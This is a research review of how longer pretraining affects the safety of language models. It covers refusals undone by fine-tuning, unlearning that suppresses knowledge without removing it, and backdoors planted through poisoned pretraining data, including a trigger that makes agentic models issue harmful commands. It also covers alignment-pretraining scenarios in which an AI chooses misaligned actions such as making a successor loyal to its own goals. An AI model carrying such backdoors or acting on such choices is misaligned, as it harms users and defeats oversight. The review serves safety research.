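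Suppose a model replies safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe replies begin with any of ten equally likely tokens, so Σu² = 0.1. If every safe reply begins with the same token, Σs² = 1 and R = −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe replies also begin with ten equally likely tokens, Σs² = 0.1 and R = −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The push towards unsafe behaviour is about eleven times weaker in the second case, although the model replies safely 90% of the time in both.

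To test this, Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe replies to the same harmful prompts. The first repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten refusal sentences, the third used ordinary replies from Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used those replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared from the same starting safety rate. This also happened when the second stage contained only ordinary instructions, which makes it less likely that the difference came from how fast the models learned unsafe replies.

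Rebound does not seem to be a complete return to the pretrained model. The team took Gemma 2 2B models whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and measured how well they still predicted the original safe replies. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the starting model, −1.152 for the model with a first stage of 128 steps and −1.041 for the one with 1,024 steps. Values closer to zero mean better prediction, so the models had retained some effect of the safety training. Those with a longer first stage also relearned the safe behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour does not explain it.

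This theory covers only fine-tuning and has no term for pretraining length. Pretraining length could still have an indirect effect if later TinyLlama checkpoints learned a narrower range of safe replies from the same examples. Nobody has tested this, but it would produce faster rebound even if dataset size had no effect. The theory also implies that two research models with identical pretraining could differ in how long their refusals last if one learned a single stock refusal and the other learned varied replies.

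### Refusals after 49B and 4T tokens

No published study appears to have been designed to give the same safety training to early and late checkpoints, try to undo it with harmful data, and count refusals. The closest is Lu and colleagues' experiment on how the last 500M tokens of pretraining affect later training. To check their results, they repeated the experiment from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, including 49B and 4T tokens. The model has 1.5B parameters, so these points are about 33 and 2,700 tokens per parameter. Unlike the TinyLlama series, this comparison starts close to the compute-optimal ratio.

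Each TinyLlama checkpoint was pretrained on another 500M tokens of web text, then fine-tuned on 100,000 instructions, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. The last stage was DPO on 60,000 pairs of replies chosen for general quality. DPO weakened safety, although it was not meant to. The model from 49B tokens refused 89.5% of harmful requests before DPO and about 57% afterwards, averaged over three benchmarks.

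Lu and colleagues report the 4T model's refusal rates only after DPO, not how far they fell. Because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, the drop can be no larger than the gap between the final rate and 100%. The table compares that limit with the measured drop at 49B tokens.

| Benchmark | Refusals lost at 49B (points) | Refusal rate after DPO at 4T | Most that could have been lost at 4T (points) |
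|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 99.7% | 0.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 70.9% | 29.1 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 84.7% | 15.3 |
| Average | 32.2 | 85.1% | 14.9 |

The longer-trained model lost less than half as many points on average. The gap on BeaverTails is too small to rely on, partly because the two measurements may not use exactly the same prompts. The other two gaps are much larger than the variation between the three repeats. The measure is also closer to actual refusals than Ji's, because a program checked for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of each reply. On models from the 49B starting point, its results matched a trained classifier's on 97% to 99% of replies.

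The learning rate is unlikely to explain this difference. It was probably much lower by 4T tokens, which should have made the 4T-token model more fragile. Both models also had the same learning rate during their final 500M tokens of pretraining.

Capability is a more likely explanation. After post-training, the model trained on 49B tokens scored about 26% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. It may have learned only a shallow habit of refusing, which general preference training easily disturbed, while the stronger 4T model may have learned to recognise a wider range of harmful requests. The 4T model could also be refusing too often, which these benchmarks can't show because they contain only harmful prompts.

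The result shows that longer pretraining does not always make refusals more fragile. One 1B model retained its refusals better through ordinary post-training when it was heavily overtrained than when it was near compute-optimal. This does not directly contradict Ji and colleagues, because a model might keep its refusals when trained for general quality but lose them quickly when trained on unsafe replies.

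### When safety concepts become readable

A model that can't yet tell harmful text from harmless text would have little basis for refusing. Before the rebound experiments, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had looked for such distinctions during pretraining in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They used 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7B model, and five datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness to typing errors. For every layer of every checkpoint, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of text in a dataset using the model's internal activations.

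The probes' accuracy rose early in pretraining and fluctuated afterward, and it was highest in the middle layers. The team also used a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining to make the finished chat model, AmberChat, more truthful. They took the average difference between the checkpoint's activations for truthful and untruthful text and added it to AmberChat's activations. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, slightly more than the 70% they got with a difference taken from AmberChat itself.

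*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) gives a more detailed timeline for OLMo 2 7B. It reports how well a classifier could detect unsafe text from the model's internal activations, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts that were flagged with the share of flagged texts that were unsafe.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Tokens per parameter | Mean F1 score |
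|---|---|---|
| 1B tokens | 0.1 | 50 |
| 42B tokens | 6 | 72 |
| 210B tokens | 30 | 77 |
| 1.7T tokens | 240 | 79 |
| Finished base model | about 700 | 80 |
| Instruction-tuned model | – | 90 |

Most of the improvement during pretraining came before the compute-optimal point of about 140B tokens, and the long stretch of pretraining after it added only a few points. Post-training then added ten. If OLMo-2-1B developed similarly, its checkpoint at 49B tokens could already distinguish much harmful text from harmless text, so lacking a concept of harm would not fully explain why it lost so many refusals. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. That information may not affect whether the model refuses, or may stop affecting it after a little further training.

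## Unlearning facts that a model has seen many times

A model that refuses to answer a question may still hold the answer, and anyone who removes the refusals can get it. Unlearning goes further than refusal training by changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen knowledge, such as personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous laboratory methods.

Longer pretraining could make unlearning harder because the model sees facts that recur across many documents more often. If the mixture of text stays the same, a fact mentioned once per billion tokens would come up 160 times in a compute-optimal run of an 8B model (160B tokens) and 15,000 times in the 15T tokens that Meta used for Llama-3-8B. A phone number on a single web page would still be seen only once unless the developer repeats the data.

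Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of unlearning the same facts from early and late checkpoints of one language model's pretraining run. The best available evidence compares rare and frequent facts within a single model, so a fact's frequency has to serve as a proxy for overtraining.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on two sets of examples at once. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains knowledge to keep. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the objective as a sum:

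L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, and α sets its weight. The simplest forget loss, called gradient ascent, is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. If p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, the ordinary loss is −log p and the forget loss is log p, so training pushes p down. Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers the forget loss from −0.1 to −4.6, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. Without a retain loss, minimizing the forget loss can wreck the rest of the model.

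There is also a more basic reason to use retained data. The ideal result of unlearning is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no method can always produce this model from the trained model and the forget set alone. One of the learners they study keeps only the smallest positive example it has seen, so it returns 3 whether it was trained on 3 and 5 or on 3 and 9. After a request to delete 3, it should return 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the trained model no longer contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart. The proofs cover simple learners like this one, not language models.

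One loss corresponds to how much of the target knowledge is gone, and the other to how much else the model has lost. A method can do well on one outcome and badly on the other.

### Suppressing an answer without removing it

Measuring removal is difficult because a model can stop giving an answer but still store the fact. Krishnan and colleagues found an extreme case with another forget loss, refusal training, which trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Their models learned to reply this way, but when given the start of a sentence containing the same fact, they still completed it with at least 98% accuracy.

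Brief retraining can expose suppressed knowledge too. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. After a model trained this way was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary, harmless instructions, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

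A lower score on the original questions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the knowledge is gone. To test removal convincingly, researchers have to ask for the knowledge in a form that the unlearning did not train on, or try to restore it with a little more training.

### Biographies repeated ten times

To test the effect of frequency, Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote biographies from templates and made 60,000 questions about the same facts. For one sixth of the people, they included ten times as many biographies, which repeated the same facts in different wording. They pretrained GPT-2-style models with 20M, 50M, 124M and 210M parameters for 100 passes over the data.

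They unlearned one type of fact at a time, using only the questions, and held out the biographies to test whether the knowledge was still there. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn people's employers from the 20M model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both the repeated and the unrepeated group. But the model still completed the repeated biographies with accuracy about 20 points higher than for the unrepeated ones.

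Before unlearning, the model completed nearly all biographies correctly, so how well a model recalls a fact is a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove. Even the unrepeated biographies had appeared at least 100 times in training, so extra exposures still affected how hard the facts were to remove well after the model had learned them.

The frequency effect appeared at all four model sizes and also with SimNPO, a forget loss that pushes less hard as the answer becomes unlikely. Refusal training produced no difference between the groups because neither lost its biographies.

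Larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to the questions. The number of tokens per parameter can't explain this, because all four models trained on the same data, so the larger ones saw fewer tokens per parameter. The unlearning settings could explain part of it, since the team used a lower learning rate and a stronger retain loss for the two largest models.

Unlearning also damaged knowledge about people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. In the 20M model, accuracy dropped by 25% on questions about these people, but by only 10% on completing their biographies. The choice of test therefore affects how much damage unlearning appears to do, as well as how well it appears to work.

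### Frequent and rare facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues then studied real facts in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They sorted the facts into low-, medium- and high-count groups, trained the model to unlearn 100 facts at a time from the low or high group, and used the medium group as the retain set.

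| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | about 360 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | about 820 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | about 170 |

Two tests measured whether facts had been removed: reworded questions, and questions asking the model whether the correct answer was true or false. For the same damage to other abilities, the model usually scored higher on reworded questions about the frequent facts than on those about the rare ones. Where it didn't, it still scored at least 99% on the true-or-false test for the frequent facts. Scores for the rare facts fell lower on both tests in every experiment.

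This evidence comes from a full-size pretraining run, but the team could not choose which facts were frequent. The model has learned far more about China than about Aruba, so the facts about their capitals, Beijing and Oranjestad, differ in more than frequency. The counts are also rough. The low-frequency group includes the fact that Shakespeare wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", with 128 appearances, although his name must appear far more often beside the short title. Errors like this put frequent facts in the low-frequency group, so they probably make the frequency effect look smaller than it is.

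Unlearning again harmed OLMo-7B on some tests but not others. Its ability to answer questions without examples fell considerably, but its scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, did not fall. During the search for good settings, unlearning made the model collapse more often than it removed the facts.

### What repetition leaves out

Both experiments compare frequent and rare facts within the same model, so the learning-rate schedule, sharpness and general ability are the same for both kinds of fact. This makes the experiments clean tests of repetition, but longer pretraining also changes those other three factors.

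Longer pretraining also repeats the knowledge that the developer wants to keep. A biography repeated ten times is learned more firmly than biographies repeated less often, but in a run ten times as long, every recurring fact gets ten times the exposures, so their relative frequencies stay the same. If removal depends on how firmly a fact is learned compared with the rest of the model's knowledge, the frequency results overstate the effect of overtraining. No experiment has separated the effect of repeating one fact more than others from the effect of repeating all of them more.

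The closest match to a checkpoint study comes from image models. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied gradient ascent to checkpoints from one training run of an image classifier. They chose a run that showed grokking, in which a network fits its training data and much later suddenly improves on new data. Unlearning became less effective across the early checkpoints, as accuracy on the images to forget rose and stayed close to accuracy on the images to keep. After grokking, accuracy on the images to forget dropped well below accuracy on the images to keep.

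They then compared the best checkpoint before grokking with one after it. After unlearning with one method on a simple network, accuracy on the images to be forgotten was 25.1% for the earlier checkpoint and 3.7% for the later one. The later checkpoints also did better on retained images, but they started from a higher level, so this is weaker evidence that unlearning did less damage to them. Without any unlearning, one network classified 79% of the retained images correctly before grokking and 100% after it.

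Unlearning in that run got harder and then easier, so a trend over part of a run may not continue. But the run lasted five to six times longer than usual training and made many passes over a small set of images, whereas language-model pretraining rarely repeats most of its text more than a few times. Liang and Li also found that grokked models had an advantage in a language experiment on fictional authors, but that experiment did not track a pretraining run either.

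### Could sharper models be easier to unlearn?

Overtrained models tend to be sharper and to forget more when fine-tuned. Since unlearning is deliberate forgetting, it might be easier in them. Chang and Khanna (2026) offer a theory that suggests this in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*. They ask whether unlearning updates push the weights away from the low point of the loss where training ended or let them settle back into it.

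The earlier calculation for a single weight extends to unlearning. With learning rate η, let h(r) be the curvature of the retain loss, h(f) the curvature of the forget loss and a the share of each step that goes to forgetting. Each step then multiplies the weight's distance from the low point by

1 − η(1 − a)h(r) + ηa·h(f)

With η = 0.1, a = 0.5, h(r) = 2 and h(f) = 6, the factor is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the weight moves 20% further away at every step. Doubling both curvatures raises the factor to 1.4, and the weight moves away faster. If the curvatures are equal, the pushes cancel and the weight stays where it is. If the retain loss curves more than the forget loss, the factor drops below 1 and the weight returns.

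In the full theory, each step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise. Higher curvature amplifies the noise and makes the weights more likely to escape. Examples whose curvature lines up closely hold the weights in place.

Facts could therefore be easier to remove from an overtrained model, but this is inferred from a theory that Chang and Khanna tested on a small image network. Escape is also a poor measure of success, because a model that has lost all its abilities has escaped too. If sharpness speeds up removal, it probably also increases the damage to other abilities.

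Chang and Khanna's conclusion that memorisation makes forgetting easier also seems to contradict other work. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that highly memorised examples are usually harder to unlearn in image classifiers. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests this is because they tend to be unusual examples that a model learns late in training, after many updates. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) found that removing more strongly memorised examples from a 220M-parameter translation model did more damage to its overall performance.

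The papers disagree partly because they use different definitions. Chang and Khanna make a whole dataset noisier, so that the network has to memorise more of it. The others rank examples by how much the model's success on each one depends on having trained on it. Neither approach measures how often a fact appears. In Chang and Khanna's theory, data with a strong, consistent signal resists unlearning, and a fact that thousands of documents agree on provides such a signal. On that reading, their theory agrees with the results for OLMo-7B.

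### When and how the model learned the fact

The order in which a model sees its training data affects unlearning, as does how often it sees the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, from 1B to 14B parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, then unlearned them with three methods that use no retain loss.

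Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In Llama 3.1 8B, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Yu and colleagues count one exception to this pattern among their 15 combinations of model and method, though their table shows two. Models that unlearned more slowly often kept more of their other abilities.

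Recency could account for part of the frequency effect in OLMo-7B. A frequent fact keeps appearing until the end of pretraining, while a rare one may have last appeared long before. But recency is no reason to expect unlearning to be harder after a longer run. If a fact appears once per billion tokens, its last appearance is about a billion tokens before the end of pretraining, whether the run lasts 160B tokens or 15T. This calculation assumes the data is evenly mixed, and the experiment covered refusals learned in fine-tuning, not facts learned in pretraining.

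The wording of the training text also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, giving each fact either one description or several paraphrases. The paraphrased facts were easier to unlearn, even though the models had learned them better. Llama 2 7B assigned a probability of 0.68 to the correct completion of unseen wordings after training on paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after single descriptions. They measured unlearning by how much other knowledge a model kept as the target knowledge fell.

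The repeated biographies in Krishnan's experiment were also reworded. If paraphrasing makes unlearning easier there too, the effect of repetition alone may be larger than the 20-point gap. Wu and colleagues found that a fact was much harder to remove when the model had learned it from a passage that also contained facts to keep. Most facts in pretraining data appear in such passages, which makes unlearning harder for natural text.

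Some facts can be harder to unlearn than others even when frequency is unlikely to be the cause. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced the internal pathways that a model used to produce invented facts, and used them to predict which facts would be hard to remove. The hard ones relied on longer pathways that ran closer to the model's output. Averaged over four methods, unlearning scored 14.1 points lower on the predicted hard set than on the standard forget set. Scores for retained facts and general knowledge were also both 2.4 points lower.

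The studies by Wu and Cheng used facts added by fine-tuning, which are a poor stand-in for facts learned in pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that two models that process images and text lost most of their knowledge of invented faces and landmarks, learned in fine-tuning, within the first epoch of unlearning. Their knowledge of real ones faded much more slowly.

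Suppressing pretrained facts can also damage a model's general ability more than suppressing fine-tuned ones. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) suppressed both kinds of knowledge in a similar model. General ability fell by at most about 10% for fine-tuned facts, compared with over 90% for pretrained facts. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the paper reports using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the fine-tuned facts but not for the pretrained ones.

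### Leaving the facts out of pretraining

A developer who knows in advance which knowledge is unwanted can filter it out of the training data instead of having to remove it from the model later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this on 6.9B-parameter models by filtering out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Each model trained on 500B tokens in pretraining and another 50B in annealing, or about 80 tokens per parameter.

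The stricter filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder filter, used on the annealing data, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the unwanted topics, but about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

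The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305M tokens of text about it. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. The team also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the unwanted topics.

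Filtering did not stop models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering also can't help with requests that arrive after training, such as a person asking a company to delete their data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on a test of the unwanted knowledge, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work in a heavily overtrained model. Every filter misses some text, and the amount missed grows with the length of the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 concerns the unwanted topic and the filter misses 2% of that text. A 550B-token run would then include 1.1M tokens on the topic. A 36T-token run like Qwen3's would include 72M, about a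 quarter as much as the team used when trying to teach the filtered models that knowledge.

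## Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data

Someone may have deliberately added some of the unwanted text that a filter misses. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the model behaves. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

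Researchers have usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. By that measure, long pretraining should protect a model, because a fixed number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the amount of clean text. Theirs is one of the few experiments that deliberately vary pretraining length and measure a safety outcome.

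### The same 250 documents in 6B to 260B tokens

The team pretrained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained 600M and 2B models on half and on double that amount. For each combination of size and training length, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the run. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

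The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team added the trigger to 300 prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the model's output rose, counting a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

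The comparison across sizes can't isolate the effect of longer pretraining, because the larger models had more parameters as well as more clean text. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. The half-length and double-length runs hold size fixed. According to charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the 600M model's backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three lengths, and the 2B model's after roughly 100 to 200. The strength of the 2B backdoor varied between lengths but did not fall steadily as clean text increased.

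### Why the count might matter more than the share

A likely reason is that the trigger almost never appears in clean text. Each poisoned document trains the model towards the hidden behaviour, and adding more ordinary web pages lowers the poisoned share without supplying counterexamples that would weaken that behaviour.

Further experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

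They also poisoned Pythia checkpoints at about 11, 22 and 43 tokens per parameter, using the same low learning rate. All three learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches. Over this range, more clean training beforehand did not make the model harder to poison.

In fine-tuning, the amount of clean data made a small difference. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and fitted the success rate with

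success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The team warns that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the trigger, the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists without that name to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have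 this effect.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't learn from it which one goes with German. The clean lists supply the contrast. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect instead. So the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount, and a long pretraining run adds mostly unrelated text.

### What a much longer run might do

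If only the number of poisoned documents matters, 250 of them would be as dangerous in the 15T tokens used to train Llama-3-8B as in a compute-optimal run of 160B tokens. But the experiments that varied training length at a fixed model size cover only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while many released small models were trained on more than 1,000. For the result to apply to those models, it would have to hold at ratios at least 25 times higher than the highest these experiments tested.

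The Pythia experiments give a reason for doubt. After planting the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In one run, which started near the end of Pythia's normal schedule, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further step weakened it less. The learning rate was also at its lowest at that stage, which probably slowed the decline. The other runs lasted at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6B tokens. That is only about 0.5 tokens per parameter, far too few to show the effect of another thousand tokens per parameter.

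Those models were trained on all their poisoned documents in a short burst, then on clean text. In the main experiment, poisoned documents appeared until the end of the run, which could have reinforced the backdoor as it faded. Timing made a large difference in the Llama fine-tuning experiments, where training on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero.

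Studies of memorised text cover longer runs and find that memorisation depends on both dilution and timing. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data up to 256 times each. An 8B model trained on 500B tokens memorised the inserted text less well than one trained on 100B tokens with the same number of copies. By the end of training, 1B models had forgotten text inserted only in the first quarter, but they remembered text inserted in the last quarter better than text spread throughout.

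Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained further past compute-optimal. They added benchmark questions to the training data of a 124M-parameter model and measured how much better it did on those questions than on unseen ones. Twelve copies of each question gave an advantage of 18 percentage points when the model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but no measurable advantage at 300. Even when the model saw 144 copies early in training, it had no measurable advantage after another 100 tokens per parameter of clean text.

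These results may overstate how quickly a backdoor would fade, because ordinary text resembles benchmark questions more than it resembles a rare trigger, so further training may erase a memorized question sooner than a backdoor. But Bordt and colleagues also attribute part of the forgetting to weight decay, which shrinks the effect of every old update, including those that planted a backdoor.

A simple calculation shows how the count rule could hold in short runs and fail in long ones. Suppose each poisoned document has the same initial effect, which then shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every T tokens of later training. If n documents are spread evenly through a run of D tokens, their combined effect at the end equals that of

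n · (T/D) · (1 − e^(−D/T))

fresh documents. When D is much smaller than T, this is close to n, so the count matters. When D is much larger, it is close to nT/D, which is proportional to the poisoned share. The table uses an invented value of T = 1T tokens for an 8B model and gives the equivalent number of fresh documents at the end of training.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 250 documents spread through the run | 250 documents in the first 80B tokens | One document per 320M tokens |
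|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B | 10 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 320B | 40 | 214 | 189 | 856 |
| 15T | 1,875 | 17 | 0 | 3,125 |

Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, 250 spread-out poisoned documents lose so little of their effect that an experiment could easily miss the change, but by 15T tokens they have lost most of it. The loss would be smaller if the backdoor fades more slowly than this, as the logarithmic decline in Pythia suggests. These numbers show only that Souly et al.'s results are compatible with strong dilution in much longer runs.

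In the last column, the number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus instead. A developer who collects a hundred times as much web text may also collect more poison, and the longer run then makes the backdoor stronger. How much poison reaches the model depends on web crawling and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method for estimating how much survives both. The 250 documents in the experiment were already in the training data, so an attacker might need to publish many more for 250 to get through.

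### Outcomes that depend on the share

For some kinds of learning, seeing examples more times does not make up for their low share of the training data, even in very long runs. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70M-parameter model on a mixture of web text and 320,000 invented biographies, which made up 20% of the data. After 512B tokens, or about 7,300 per parameter, the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times but recalled almost none of them, whereas at higher shares it learned many. They attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters for web text until the biographies become common enough to be worth storing.

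A single backdoor needs far less capacity than 320,000 biographies, so it may never reach this limit. But the experiment rules out a general law that a model learns whatever it sees often enough.

General damage from bad data also depends on its share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much random corruption raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law in the corrupted share, and the fitted constants changed as training went on. Unlike a trigger, this corrupted text affects the same predictions that clean text teaches, so the two compete directly.

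### Whether backdoors survive post-training

A backdoor in a base model matters less if safety training removes it. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their German-switching Pythia model to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose.

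In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used ordinary post-training instead. They pretrained models from 604M to 7B parameters on 100B tokens each, then applied instruction tuning and DPO. A backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, or about 1M tokens, which is not far from the 420,000 in the later study. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, even at 0.1%, so the gibberish result may not hold for more harmful behaviours.

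The newest test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), adds reinforcement learning. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models to carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and planted a backdoor that made the models issue a harmful command. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts triggered the backdoor once all post-training was finished.

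| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 100B | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 100B | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 100B | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the 4B model and the more effective trigger, the success rate barely changed after instruction tuning: it was 92.0% after that stage, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a clean DPO stage deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. The experiments differ in the hidden behaviour and the DPO data as well as in when the poison was introduced, so they don't show that backdoors from pretraining are generally harder to remove.

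The backdoor was weakest in the model with the most tokens per parameter, but that was also the smallest model. Hu and colleagues attribute the trend to size, suggesting that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training. As with the Pythia suite, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues' study has the same limitation, and they ask for further work on training length.

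When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single 4B model, so their newer study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for this kind of backdoor. A backdoor that survives at that rate could still matter for a widely used system, but it is much weaker than the gibberish backdoor that 250 documents produced before any post-training.

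Heavy overtraining might make backdoors easier to remove in post-training, since overtrained models tend to forget more when fine-tuned. But the backdoors might still survive if the post-training data never contains the trigger. Testing this would require training one model in short and long runs with the same poison, annealing the learning rate in both, and then applying identical post-training. None of these studies includes that comparison.

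## Safety training placed inside pretraining

Several research teams have moved part of safety training into pretraining so that safe behaviour might survive all later training, as attackers who poison pretraining data intend their planted behaviour to do. Most of the teams' models were trained on 30 to 350 tokens per parameter, compared with 1,875 for Llama-3-8B, and few of the experiments vary the length of the run. The evidence on whether these methods would work in a heavily overtrained model is therefore mostly indirect.

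### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from the descriptions of AI in their pretraining data. They pretrained 6.9B-parameter models on 500B tokens of web text, followed by 50B tokens of midtraining, for a total of 80 tokens per parameter. To one model's data they added about 5.5B tokens of synthetic documents, such as news articles, papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. They gave a second model the same amount of text about AIs that act badly. For a third, they replaced documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, with other text.

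They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
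| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
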